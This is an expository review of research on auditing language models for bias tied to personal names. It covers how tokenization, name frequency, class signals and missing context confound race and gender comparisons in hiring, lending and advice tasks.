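Black and White names differ little in rarity for men but a lot for women, so an audit that uses only men's names could miss most of any effect of rarity.

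Such an effect would produce a racial gap even if the model treated split names from every group alike. Suppose a model takes 2 points off the score of every applicant whose name is split. In Nayeem and Rafiei's sample, 82.4% of Black names and 52.8% of White names are split in every tokenizer. If applicants' names followed those shares, Black applicants would score 0.59 points lower than White applicants on average.

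### Rare and famous names in older models

Wolfe and Caliskan also tested how four models of that period represented rare names. They took 1,000 Reddit sentences containing the name Taylor, replaced Taylor with each name in turn, and measured how much the name's internal vector changed from sentence to sentence. The vectors of rarer names changed less. The rank correlation between a name's frequency and the similarity of its vectors across sentences was between −0.52 and −0.76, depending on the model and layer.

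The evidence that rarity makes associations worse is less consistent. In BERT, rarer non-White names were closer to unpleasant words, with a correlation of 0.49 between frequency and pleasantness. But this result used lists of 25 words, and with lists of eight the correlation was −0.02. In the other three models, no correlation exceeded 0.23. Among women's names in BERT, the common ones were more strongly associated with family over career.

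The paper's explanation was that the models overfit rare names, tying them too closely to the few contexts where they appear in the training text. Wolfe (2022), in *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, later reported a bug in one of the two measurements supporting this explanation. After the correction, the correlation with frequency was no longer significant.

Frequent names can have the opposite problem when one famous person accounts for many of the mentions. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020), in *You are grounded!*, gave the largest GPT-2 model the single word "Donald", and it predicted "Trump" as the next word with a probability of 70.8%. After a sentence introducing Donald as the user's best friend, the probability was still 34.1%. They also had the model complete "Donald is a" 50 times. A sentiment classifier gave the completions an average negativity of 0.546, against 0.331 for all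 names, a difference of almost three standard deviations.

These effects depended on the training text. On average across four prompts, the largest GPT-2, trained on web pages, completed the surnames of 44.7% of people prominent in the news. The first GPT, trained on fiction, completed 5.3%. The effects also depended on fine-tuning. Shwartz and colleagues swapped two names in questions where the swap should have made no difference, and a large RoBERTa model changed its answer 9.8% of the time, rising to 34.6% for the name Hillary. A version fine-tuned on puzzles that use names interchangeably changed its answer only 2.5% of the time.

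*Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) tried to separate the effect of token count from the effects of race and gender. An and Rudinger chose 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of race, gender and token count, and inserted them into multiple-choice questions about social situations. For each name, they recorded how often wrong answers containing a particular word misled the model. For example, wrong answers containing "violent" misled BERT in 183 of 5,457 trials with the name Nichelle. They used the rates for 736 words as each name's profile.

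An and Rudinger then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the profiles which of two groups a name belonged to, where chance accuracy is 50%. For BERT, accuracy was close to 100% for most pairs of groups, including those that differed only in race or only in token count. The results were weaker for RoBERTa and GPT-2. So token count and demographics each predicted behaviour when the other was fixed, but profiles can differ without one being worse. An and Rudinger did not hold name frequency fixed, so the differences by token count may reflect how often the names appeared in training.

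### Matched names in current models

Nayeem and Rafiei carried out a closer comparison with newer models. Their method, NameTrace, compares one-token names with split names from the same racial and gender group. They built 200 pairs, 25 for each of eight groups. One name in each pair is a single token in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, and the other takes two or three tokens in all three. They ranked possible pairs by a score in which lower is better:

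match score = |difference in log count| + 0.25 × |difference in length| + 1.5 × |difference in racial share| + 1.5 × |difference in gender share| + 0.25 if the first letters differ

The "count" is again the number of people with the name, and a "share" is the proportion of them in the name's main racial group or gender. One extra letter therefore counts as much as a difference of about 28% in the number of people with the name.

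The prompt described a fellowship, a job, a patient or a loan, gave the same evidence for both names, and ended "In one adjective, [NAME] seems". NameTrace converts the internal values at a middle layer into probabilities for a short list of adjectives and adds them up:

S(name) = the sum over adjectives of [probability of the adjective × its weight]

The weights come from a public sentiment dictionary and run from −5 to 5. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5.00, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For the patient, the signs are reversed, so that "worried" counts as greater medical concern. Take these three adjectives with invented probabilities:

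| Name | "excellent" | "promising" | "lacking" | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emily | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Emilee | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Both names have a 30% chance of a favourable adjective, but Emily's score is 0.08 higher because more of that 30% goes to the stronger adjective.

The researchers used 100 pairs to choose the adjectives and one layer per model, then measured the gap on the other 100. A positive number means the one-token name scored higher. The last column shows the same formula applied to the model's final output.

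| Task | Three models, middle layer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-3B | Three models, final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 0.131 | 0.366 | 0.026 | 0.001 | −0.027 |
| Hiring | 0.072 | 0.200 | 0.013 | 0.004 | −0.100 |
| Clinical concern | 0.059 | 0.170 | 0.004 | 0.004 | −0.213 |
| Lending | 0.051 | 0.154 | 0.002 | −0.003 | 0.081 |

All four average gaps at the middle layer are statistically distinguishable from zero and positive in each of the eight demographic groups, but Qwen accounts for more than 90% of each average gap. At the final output, which determines the word the model produces, the hiring and clinical gaps reverse, and the fellowship gap is no longer distinguishable from zero. In an extension to eight models, seven significantly favoured the split names in their output on the hiring task. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that some models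 process the two kinds of name differently, but no evidence that splitting a name harms a job applicant.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the gap carries over to new names by subtracting the average gap in the first 100 pairs from the gap in the second 100. This reduced the fellowship gap from 0.131 to 0.004, hiring from 0.072 to 0.008, clinical concern from 0.059 to −0.007 and lending from 0.051 to 0.014. A few odd names therefore cannot explain the result. But the same matching procedure produced both halves, so any difference it missed would be present in both.

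The last experiment changed the models' internal values directly. For each task, the researchers calculated a direction, d, that separates favourable from unfavourable adjectives inside the model. In a separate set of 200 pairs, they added a multiple of d to the values at the one-token name and subtracted it at the split name. They then reversed the edit and compared the model's probabilities in a forced choice between the two candidates. The difference was 0.153 for Qwen, 0.155 for Llama and 0.094 for Ministral, and it had the expected sign in at least 195 of the 200 pairs for every model. In Qwen and Llama, the effect exceeded those of random directions, directions from other tasks and directions with shuffled adjectives. In Ministral, it clearly exceeded them only at a slightly earlier layer.

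This shows that the direction can affect a choice, but not that tokenization does, because the researchers edited the model's representation of the candidate and did not change the tokens. The same edit would presumably work even if both names were single tokens.

Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that they could not observe how often each name appeared in pretraining, and they do not treat tokenization as an isolated cause. Each pair matches two names by number of bearers, but a name that is a single token in three different vocabularies has probably appeared more often in text than one that is not. The paired names therefore probably still differ in how common they are in the training data.

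### Separating the split from the rarity

*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) isolates the effect of splitting a string into several tokens instead of keeping it as one. A tokenizer ranks chunks of text and keeps only the first K in its vocabulary. Chunks just above and just below this cut-off are similar, so a jump in the model's behaviour there is probably an effect of being in the vocabulary. In a small model, inclusion raised the probability of the corresponding characters by up to 17 times. This result measures how likely a model is to produce a string, which may have little to do with how it rates a person with that name.

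The other design keeps the text the same and changes only how it is split into tokens. A vocabulary that contains "Emily" normally also contains smaller pieces that spell it. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) gave models text in such unusual splits without retraining the models, and they kept much of their performance. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) did the same with randomly chosen splits and found that robustness varied by language.

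An auditor with access to an open model could apply this to names by submitting the same résumé with "Emily" as one token and then as two. The name's spelling, associations and frequency in training would stay the same, so a consistent change in the score would have to come from the split. The test is imperfect because a split "Emily" is unfamiliar to the model, whereas "Emilee" is normally split.

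There is also some evidence that a name's frequency matters more than its token count. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) found that small models filling in a blank favoured more popular names but showed no notable preference by token count. However, they used only popular names and judged the token-count result from a chart.

### Frequency and spelling in résumé search

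Some screening systems turn each résumé and job description into a vector and select the résumés most similar to the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three models on this task with 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions. They put a first name and the surname Williams at the top of each résumé, then checked whether the 10% of résumés most similar to each job description contained more White or more Black names than expected by chance.

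The test used two sets of White names. Names in the first set were about 5.5 times as frequent in text as the Black men's names, in proportion to the US population. Names in the second set were about as frequent as the Black men's names.

| White names used | Tests favouring White names | Tests favouring Black names |
|---|---|---|
| About 5.5 times as frequent | 85.1% | 8.6% |
| About equally frequent | 22.2% | 51.9% |

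The choice of White names reversed the direction of the result. Frequency is the obvious explanation, since the researchers chose the names to vary it, but Daniel, Wilbert and Aileen also differ from John, Joe and Hope in other ways that could have contributed.

Document length also affected the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés to a name and a job title, using the first set of names, the share of tests favouring White names fell to 62.9% and the share favouring Black names rose to 33.3%. In such a short résumé, the name makes up more of the text that the model compares with the job description.

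Spelling, like frequency, is hard to separate from race. Kong (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval*, audited a search model with 60 first names and tried to predict each name's effect on part of the score from the other 59. The names' race and gender explained 10.9% of the variation, short letter sequences explained 12.8%, and the two together explained 18.6%. Because spelling varies with race and gender, these figures cannot show which the model responded to. In a smaller test, substituting invented strings changed the total score by 13.7% on average, compared with 11.4% for swapping names, so a large response to a name swap is weak evidence that the model is responding to race or gender.

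### What matching can and cannot remove

If a model's tokenizer is public, as even GPT-5's is, an auditor can easily match names on token count, so that both groups' names are split into the same number of tokens. The match holds only for that tokenizer. An and Rudinger note that "Nancy" is one token in BERT and two in GPT-2, so an auditor who uses one list of names on several models needs to check it against each model's tokenizer.

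Frequency is harder to match because developers often do not publish their training text. Wilson and Caliskan used counts from Dolma because the training text of the models they studied was undisclosed. Even an exact count can mislead, because it can include uses of a word that are not names. Their most frequent names included Kenya, May, Hope and Virginia, and many of the matches for these must refer to a country, a month, a feeling or a state. A name can also appear in very different contexts from another name with the same count, as "Donald" did in GPT-2's training text, and matching on frequency does not remove the resulting associations.

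Matching names on frequency and token count can also remove too much of the gap. Both depend on the training data, where a group's names may appear less often because the web contains less text about its members. Suppose a model scores Black names 3 points lower when the names are typical of real applicants, but only 1 point lower after matching. If the matching is accurate, rarity and splitting cannot explain the remaining point, so the matched result helps in finding the cause. But real applicants use their own names, so the model would still score Black applicants the full 3 points lower.

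The matched names may also be unusual for their group. To match rare Black names, a researcher has to pick rare White names, and these may suggest an older person or a different social class.

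## What a name signals besides race and gender

Two names can be equally common and split into the same number of tokens but still suggest different kinds of people. Parents' choices of names vary with their education, income, religion and generation, so a name gives clues to all of these. Any clue that differs between the Black and White names in an audit is a confound.

### What people infer from a name

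Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, chose names from New York birth records for 1994 to 2012, which include the mother's race and education. For both DaQuan and Jabari, about 92% of the children given the name had Black mothers. But only 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had any college education, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari.

Gaddis then asked 7,881 online respondents which race they associated with each name in a set. The table groups the names by how many of the mothers who chose them had been to college.

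| Mothers' education | Black names recognised as Black | White names recognised as White |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 91.8% | 64.0% |
| Middle half | 76.8% | 73.2% |
| Highest quarter | 59.5% | 75.7% |

The names that most reliably signal a Black applicant tend to be given by less educated mothers, while those that most reliably signal a White applicant tend to be given by more educated mothers. A recognition check like Bertrand and Mullainathan's is sensible, but an auditor who keeps only the most recognisable names will probably widen the class difference between the Black and White lists.

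People also associate names with class when asked directly. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys in which respondents rated 1,000 full names on education, income or social class. They rated White and Asian names highest, Black names lower and Hispanic names lowest. Bertrand and Mullainathan, by contrast, found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on the résumés in their study. Both findings could be right, because an employer may associate a name with a class without acting on it.

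Names also signal citizenship. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity* (Crabtree, Kim and colleagues, 2023), about 4,000 people rated 600 full names. They were roughly 20 percentage points less likely to think that someone with a Hispanic name was a US citizen than someone with a White name. In *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023), people rated 336 first names on 26 social and personal characteristics. The ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender, so two auditors who each pick a few Black women's names may choose names that give quite different impressions.

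Names also signal age. Bertrand and Mullainathan's names came from births in the 1970s, so people with those names are now typically around 50, while the oldest children in Gaddis's records are 32. This need not create a racial gap if the Black and White names come from the same years, but it could if they come from different generations. Religion is particularly hard to separate from ethnicity in Arab names, since a reader may react to an assumed faith. *Signaling ethnic-national origin through names?* adds that social context affects which of a name's signals matter.

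### What models infer from a name

In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) checked the names used in their audit of hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 30 full names, five for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. They showed four models each name without a résumé and asked about the person's race, gender and social status, and how familiar the name was. Ten volunteers then rated the same names.

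The models and the volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they disagreed about status. One model rated the Black names as lower status in 93% of its answers, Qwen never did, and the volunteers did in 56% of their ratings. No model or volunteer rated a White name as lower status. The human figure is rough because it rests on 100 ratings by ten people whom the researchers recruited themselves.

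The volunteers rated Black names as less familiar than White ones (3.01 against 3.95 on a five-point scale), and they judged people with Hispanic names to be foreign-born 95% of the time. Morla and colleagues therefore do not attribute any result for the Hispanic names to race.

Asking a model what a name suggests is a partly circular way to check for confounds. To find out whether a gap reflects class rather than race, an auditor needs a separate measure of each name's class. But a model that rates Lakisha as lower status may be drawing on the same racial association that the audit is meant to detect. Human ratings come from outside the model, although racial stereotypes affect them too. The model's answers are still useful for finding out which associations it could act on.

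Language models might not act on the other things a name signals. In the four hiring tests where Morla and colleagues found a group difference that remained after correction for multiple testing, White men's names scored lowest. A penalty for low-status names would have produced the opposite result. Ease of pronunciation fits the result better, because volunteers found White men's names harder to say than the average of the other groups. But White men's names still scored lowest in three of the four tests after the researchers removed names with the surname Schroeder, which included the hardest name to say.

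A name can also convey much less inside a longer prompt than it does alone. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) put a first name such as Tyrone in a short note before a request for advice, then asked the model whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 identified users with Black names as Black in only 8.6% to 35.6% of cases, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 did so in 4.7% to 11.2%. Morla and colleagues also used surnames, including Washington and Jackson, which probably made the signal stronger. Their perfect recognition rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model infers from a first name in a real request.

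### Different cues for the same group

Tonneau and colleagues compared first names with three other ways to convey race: African American English, an earlier conversation written by a member of the group, and an explicit statement such as "User is a Black male". They sent GPT-5.2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 a total of 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. The correct answers to these questions do not depend on the user's race or gender.

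The direction of the gap often depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least one cue produced a gap favouring Black users and another produced a gap favouring White users, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. Gender gaps also reversed direction between cues in eight of the nine combinations. Names mostly produced gaps close to zero, while dialect and explicit statements often produced larger ones.

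Tonneau and colleagues also counted how often a single cue disagreed with the direction that most cues agreed on in each combination. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. They conclude that an audit with one cue would misstate the direction of the gap in a quarter to a third of cases. However, the majority may be wrong, so the figures measure disagreement, not error. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, and for gender they never did. The study used up to a million prompts for each list of names and each task, enough to detect very small gaps, so some of the reversals may be too small to matter in practice.

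For each prompt, the researchers also measured how much a cue changed the answer compared with no cue. These changes correlated at about 0.98 between Black and White versions of the same cue, but only at about 0.66 between different cues for the same group. The difference is less striking than it looks, because part of it must come from the format. A name adds a short note to the prompt, whatever the name is, while a dialect cue rewrites the whole request.

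The dialect results show that a cue can affect an answer without any sign that the model has inferred race. OLMo 2 never identified users of African American English as Black, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models. The comparison was with standard English, so the model may have responded to grammar or informality.

When a model did infer race, the inference often predicted its answer better than the cue did. GPT-5.2 suggested salaries $1,239 higher when it inferred that the user was Black than when it inferred that the user was White. The difference by the race the researchers had intended to signal was $238. But this comparison does not separate race from class, at least when the cue is a name. If models resemble Gaddis's respondents, the names they most readily identify as Black will also tend to suggest less education.

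Sometimes the choice of cue makes no detectable difference. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested four open-weight models on six cases of acute pain. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others conveyed them only through a name. No difference between groups remained statistically significant after correction with either cue, although the study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The researchers used two names per group because, with only one, they could not have separated the effect of the name from the effect of the group.

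### Names and descriptions on the same résumé

Keita and colleagues built résumés that contained several cues at once. They completed 2,484 anonymous résumés in twelve versions each, covering two genders and six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. The versions differed in four ways:

- the name and a title such as Mr. or Mrs.
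- the pronouns after the name
- a clause about affiliations and, for some groups, a language
- gender-coded descriptors, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women

Five older models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) evaluated every version both as an ordinary recruiter under time pressure and as a senior expert with fairness training. Across the ten combinations of model and role, the male version's average salary was 0.98% to 2.82% higher, or $756 to $2,715 a year. The senior role significantly narrowed the gap in only seven of 15 comparisons and widened it in two.

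To find out how much of the gap came from the descriptors, the researchers took 300 of the résumés in White and Black versions and gave some male names the female descriptors and some female names the male ones. "Header" here means the name, title and pronouns. The last column is the difference between the original male and female versions.

| Model and role | Male header | Male descriptors | Both |
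|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41% | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior | −0.19% | +1.49% | +1.29% |
| DeepSeek, senior | +0.45% | +1.51% | +1.96% |
| Llama, senior | +1.99% | +1.68% | +3.67% |
| Mistral, senior | +0.47% | +2.85% | +3.32% |

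The descriptors raised the salary in all eight cases. The header had a statistically significant effect in four: Llama in both roles, and DeepSeek and Mistral as the recruiter. In those four, it accounted for 32% to 59% of the gap. That range overstates the typical share because it leaves out the cases where the header had little or no effect. Averaged over all eight cases, the header added about 0.8% to the salary and the descriptors added 1.8%, so the header accounted for about 30% of the gap.

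The title and pronouns in the header state the gender outright, so even the header effect is not the effect of a first name. The male descriptors included phrases that a recruiter could reasonably treat as qualifications, such as "senior manager" and "board committee chair", so the descriptor effect is not simply a response to gendered language either.

The gender gap for the same candidates differed across the three outputs. The models' lists of recommended jobs differed greatly between male and female versions, but most of that difference seems to be noise. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, the top five jobs for the male and female versions overlapped as much as the top five from two answers to an identical prompt. The first job listed was managerial 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points more often for men.

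In the written recommendations, women received more adjectives about warmth and men more about assertiveness, largely because the models repeated the descriptors. In the 300-résumé experiment, only one of the 16 header effects on these adjectives was statistically significant, and it went against the stereotype. Auditing only the recommendations would therefore have shown a gap that had little to do with names, although the job lists showed almost no gap.

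The results for race varied more between models, and they show another problem with bundled cues, which can signal some groups more clearly than others. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group behind each version, the models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American ones in 48% of answers and the White ones in 8%. The models also gave these last two groups the lowest salaries on average. They may have favoured candidates with a clear minority identity, or rewarded something in the affiliations, such as a second language.

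### How to separate race from class

The crossed design that Keita and colleagues used for headers and descriptors would also work for race and class. An auditor would choose Black and White names that people have rated for both, for example from the data of Crabtree and colleagues or Elder and Hayes, and include all four combinations of race and class. The average scores here are invented.

| | Names suggesting more education | Names suggesting less education |
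|---|---|---|
| White names | 74 | 71 |
| Black names | 73 | 69 |

An audit that used only the most recognisable names would mostly compare the top left cell with the bottom right one and report a racial gap of 5 points. Within each level of education, White and Black names differ by only 1 or 2 points, or 1.5 on average. The class gap within each race is 3 or 4 points, or 3.5 on average. The two averages add up to the 5-point gap.

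Black and White names with matching class ratings are hard to find. In the surveys by Crabtree and colleagues, most White names had higher class ratings than most Black names, so a matched pair would include a name that is unusual for at least one of the groups. Black names that suggest more education are also weaker signals of race. Suppose a model lowers an applicant's score by 3 points whenever it recognises a name as Black, and its recognition rates match those of Gaddis's respondents. The average penalty would be about 2.8 points for names in the lowest quarter of mothers' education and 1.8 for those in the highest. The racial gap would seem to shrink as class rises, even though the model penalises every recognised name equally. The auditor therefore also needs to match the Black names on how often the model recognises them as Black.

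Researchers can instead state class explicitly and vary it independently of the name. Crabtree and colleagues tried a version of this with people, telling 1,858 respondents that a named person had a high school degree, a degree from a state university or one from an Ivy League university. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names who had the same degree, though the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates. Stating a degree on a résumé therefore does not remove all the assumptions about class that people draw from a name, perhaps because they also infer family background from it. An audit of a model could add a parent's occupation or a scholarship for low-income students to half of the résumés under each name. If the racial gap shrinks when résumés state the applicant's background, assumptions about class probably contributed to it.

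*Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) tested a direct sign of low income as well as names. It asked three models to recommend New York apartments from a fixed list, and some versions of the prompt disclosed that the renter had a housing voucher, a public rent subsidy. Of 48 planned comparisons between identity cues, 47 showed no significant difference after correction. The exception was a small effect of the voucher in one model, which favoured the renter and was within the variation between repeated runs. The method is a useful precedent, but the audit found almost no gap to explain, so it cannot show how race and class combine.

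### When class is part of the effect of race

Some researchers would object to controlling for class at all. Crabtree and colleagues point out that class and other attributes may combine with race to drive real-world discrimination, in which case they are part of what an experiment on race should measure. If a model gives Lakisha a lower score because it identifies the name as Black and associates Black people with poverty, race affects the score through the assumption about class, and holding class fixed would hide that part of the discrimination.

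A model can also respond to class directly. It might score DaQuan below Jabari, although the two are equally distinctive as Black names, and Cheyanne below Claire, although both are mostly White names. If an audit compares Black names like DaQuan with White names like Claire, part of the gap would then reflect the class difference between the names the auditor chose.

Whether class is a confound therefore depends on the question. If an auditor wants to know what causes a gap, class is a rival explanation to race, and the crossed design is the way to test it. But the class associations of names belong in the estimate if the question is whether Black applicants receive lower scores under the names they actually have. Class is then a confound only to the extent that the auditor chose unrepresentative names.

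Only 18.9% of the Black children in Gaddis's New York records had a name more common among children of Black mothers than among children of White mothers. Many of the others had names popular with both groups, such as Anthony and Kayla. An audit that uses names like DaQuan and Lakisha therefore measures how a model treats a minority of Black applicants, probably including those whose names suggest the lowest class. Combining common first names with distinctively Black surnames would be more representative, but might signal race too weakly. Gaddis mentions a field experiment on employers that did this and found no discrimination. In Gaddis's own survey, respondents still took 67.9% of White first names to be White when a Black surname followed.

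## When a learned association changes a decision

Training text can explain a score gap only if the model has learned an association with the name and that association changes its decision. Studies of bias often measure only the association. A model may express an association without acting on it, and an association too weak to show up in a test may still change a close decision. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025), a survey of the field, nonetheless treats biased word associations, generated text and decisions as three forms of the same underlying bias.

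### Chilean surnames and social status

Abdullah X (2026) measured the two steps separately in *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*. The study concerns social class, not race or gender, and uses Chilean surnames because earlier research on more than four million Santiago residents found that high-status surnames cluster together and are concentrated in wealthy neighbourhoods.

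The test used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames. The rare surnames served as a control, because elite surnames are often unusual too.

Abdullah X measured the association in two ways. In the forced version, the model had to divide 100 points among outcomes ranked by status, once for the prestige of the person's university and once for the type of secondary school. The association score is the average number of points given to high-status outcomes. The other version let the model abstain by answering that a surname alone was not enough to tell.

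In the decision tests, the models scored 192 invented profiles in academic selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and a fixed formula gave its correct score. The models scored every profile with no name, with an elite surname and with a common surname. They also scored a smaller set with rare surnames. Each of the eight models answered 1,032 prompts in total.

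The table shows the difference between elite and common surnames. A positive number means that the elite surnames scored higher.

| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision (standard deviations) | Passed equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 | No |
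| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | −0.034 | No |

The association was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. When Abdullah X compared elite surnames with rare ones instead, the association was significant in all eight models, so rarity cannot explain it.

The results changed when the models could abstain. GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano, DeepSeek and Qwen declined to infer status from any surname, although two of them had shown strong associations in the forced version. Gemini inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others. An auditor could report a strong association in GPT-5.4 Mini or none, depending on whether the question allowed the model to abstain.

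The decision effects were small in every model. A statistically non-significant result may only mean there was too little data, so Abdullah X also ran an equivalence test. Before collecting the data, the study set 0.10 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Five models passed, meaning that one test showed the model's effect was above −0.10 and another showed it was below +0.10.

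The two GPT models failed because their estimates were too imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.4 Mini runs from about −0.15 to 0.04 standard deviations, so a modest penalty for elite surnames remains possible. Llama slightly favoured elite surnames, and its interval reaches about 0.19.

The margin is fairly generous. If scores follow a bell curve and the top half of applicants pass, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations changes the pass rate by about 4 percentage points, nearly twice the racial gap of 2.1 points that Kline and colleagues found among human employers. The estimates for the five models that passed are much smaller than the margin, and the largest would change the pass rate by about 1.2 points.

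### Whether stronger associations lead to larger effects

If models act on their associations, models with stronger associations should show larger effects on their decisions. Across the eight models, the correlation between association strength and effect size was only 0.20. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so a strong relationship could still exist.

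That correlation also uses raw score points, although Llama and DeepSeek scored the profiles on a much narrower scale than the other models. With the standardised effects in the table, it becomes about −0.19. Abdullah X also compared pairs of elite and common surnames within each model, which gave 80 data points and a correlation of 0.07. This estimate is more precise, but less precise than one from 80 independent points, because the same surnames appear in all eight models.

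The effects on decisions are so close to zero that they leave little variation to correlate with anything, so the results for individual models are better evidence. Gemini rated elite surnames 62 points higher for high status on a 100-point scale, but it gave otherwise identical profiles almost the same score with either kind of surname.

The separate results for each setting show little sign of opposite effects cancelling out. An elite surname might, for example, help an applicant for a fellowship but hurt someone seeking legal aid, if the model treats the name as a sign that the person can afford a lawyer. The most notable result for a single setting was an advantage of half a point for elite surnames in Llama's academic selections, and it was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

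The study also shows why comparing a named profile with an anonymous one is a poor substitute for comparing two names. Qwen scored profiles with a surname lower than profiles without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. An audit that compared only elite surnames with anonymous profiles would have found a penalty for elite status.

These results come from prompts that gave the models plenty of relevant evidence and, in most cases, explicit weights for combining it. Removing the weights, or moving the name into the file's metadata, produced no significant difference between elite and common surnames after correction. Abdullah X also planned repeated runs and an English version, but cancelled them because the project had spent $7.10, which was over the $6.75 limit for starting them.

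Older evidence is consistent with this. Abdullah X cites a 2021 study in which Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared associations inside hundreds of trained models with bias in the models' practical use and found no correlation that held across settings.

### Evidence that associations and choices go together

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, by contrast, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a less direct test and concluded that models still form biased associations even when they avoid discriminatory answers to direct questions about stereotypes. PNAS published the work in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*.

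*Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a test that resembles the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to study people's automatic associations. In its example, a model is given the names John and Sara and a list of words that might include "professional", "baby" and "kitchen", and it links the words with the names. Most of the models that passed direct tests of bias still made racist and sexist associations. When *Could you be wrong* followed up with a prompt to question the answer, ChatGPT immediately pointed out the bias.

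Bai and colleagues also gave the models decisions to make, and found that the word associations predicted these decisions better than associations measured from word vectors did. This supports the link more directly than an association test alone, but putting both tasks in a single prompt probably made the link look stronger. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks because a model has no equivalent to a group of people, in which a researcher can compare each person's associations with that person's choices.

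The model's own word associations were therefore in its context when it made the decision. If it had just linked Sara with "kitchen", a stereotypical decision was a more natural continuation of the text. The correlation may partly reflect this consistency with the earlier answer. A better test would run the tasks in separate conversations and compare averages across many names, as the Chilean study did with its surname pairs.

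The decisions also involved comparing people. GPT-4 made fewer biased choices when the prompt did not require a comparison, though some bias remained. In the Chilean study, the models scored each profile separately, which may partly explain the smaller effects.

### Why missing information can matter

A name has more influence when the rest of the prompt leaves the answer open, because models learn to use whatever helps them predict their training text. If a text doesn't say what a bicycle is worth, anything that hints at the seller's circumstances, including a name, helps to predict the price. The name adds almost nothing once the text states the bicycle's value.

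A weighted average gives a rough idea of the effect:

estimate = w × (value suggested by the name) + (1 − w) × (value suggested by everything else)

Here w is the weight on the name, between 0 and 1. If two names are associated with prices $80 apart, the gap between the estimates is $80 × w. With no other information, w is close to 1 and the gap is close to $80. At a weight of 0.05, the gap is only $4, even though the association is just as strong. The formula shows how a language model can have a strong association and make almost no use of it, though the model does not literally calculate the formula.

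BBQ, a set of questions for testing bias that Alicia Parrish and colleagues introduced in 2022, includes some situations where the text gives enough information to answer and others where it doesn't. A model can use a stereotype to fill in missing information, but when the text supports an answer, a stereotype can change that answer only if the model overrides the evidence.

Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) tested the idea directly in *What's in a Name?*, the study that included the bicycle example. Their main model was a version of GPT-4 from 2023, so the results are dated. They asked for advice about a named person in 14 situations, such as buying a car from someone or predicting an election. They wrote three versions of each situation, with different amounts of detail, and sent every version 100 times with each of 40 names.

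In the shortest bicycle prompt, the user asked what to offer the named seller and gave no details. The next version added the bicycle's model and year. The last also gave its value in a price guide, $500. This "anchor" gave the language model a figure close to the answer without changing anything about the seller.

The table shows the average answer for White names minus the average for Black names.

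| Question | No details | Description | Description and number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a bicycle | $80 | $4 | $0 |
| Offer for a car | $2,308 | $24 | $146 |
| Offer for a house | −$3,152 | $26,818 | $263 |
| Chance of winning a city council seat | 0 points | 0 points | 7 points |

The bicycle results fit the weighted average well. The average offer was $154 for White names and $74 for Black names when the prompt gave no details, and $394 for both when it included the anchor.

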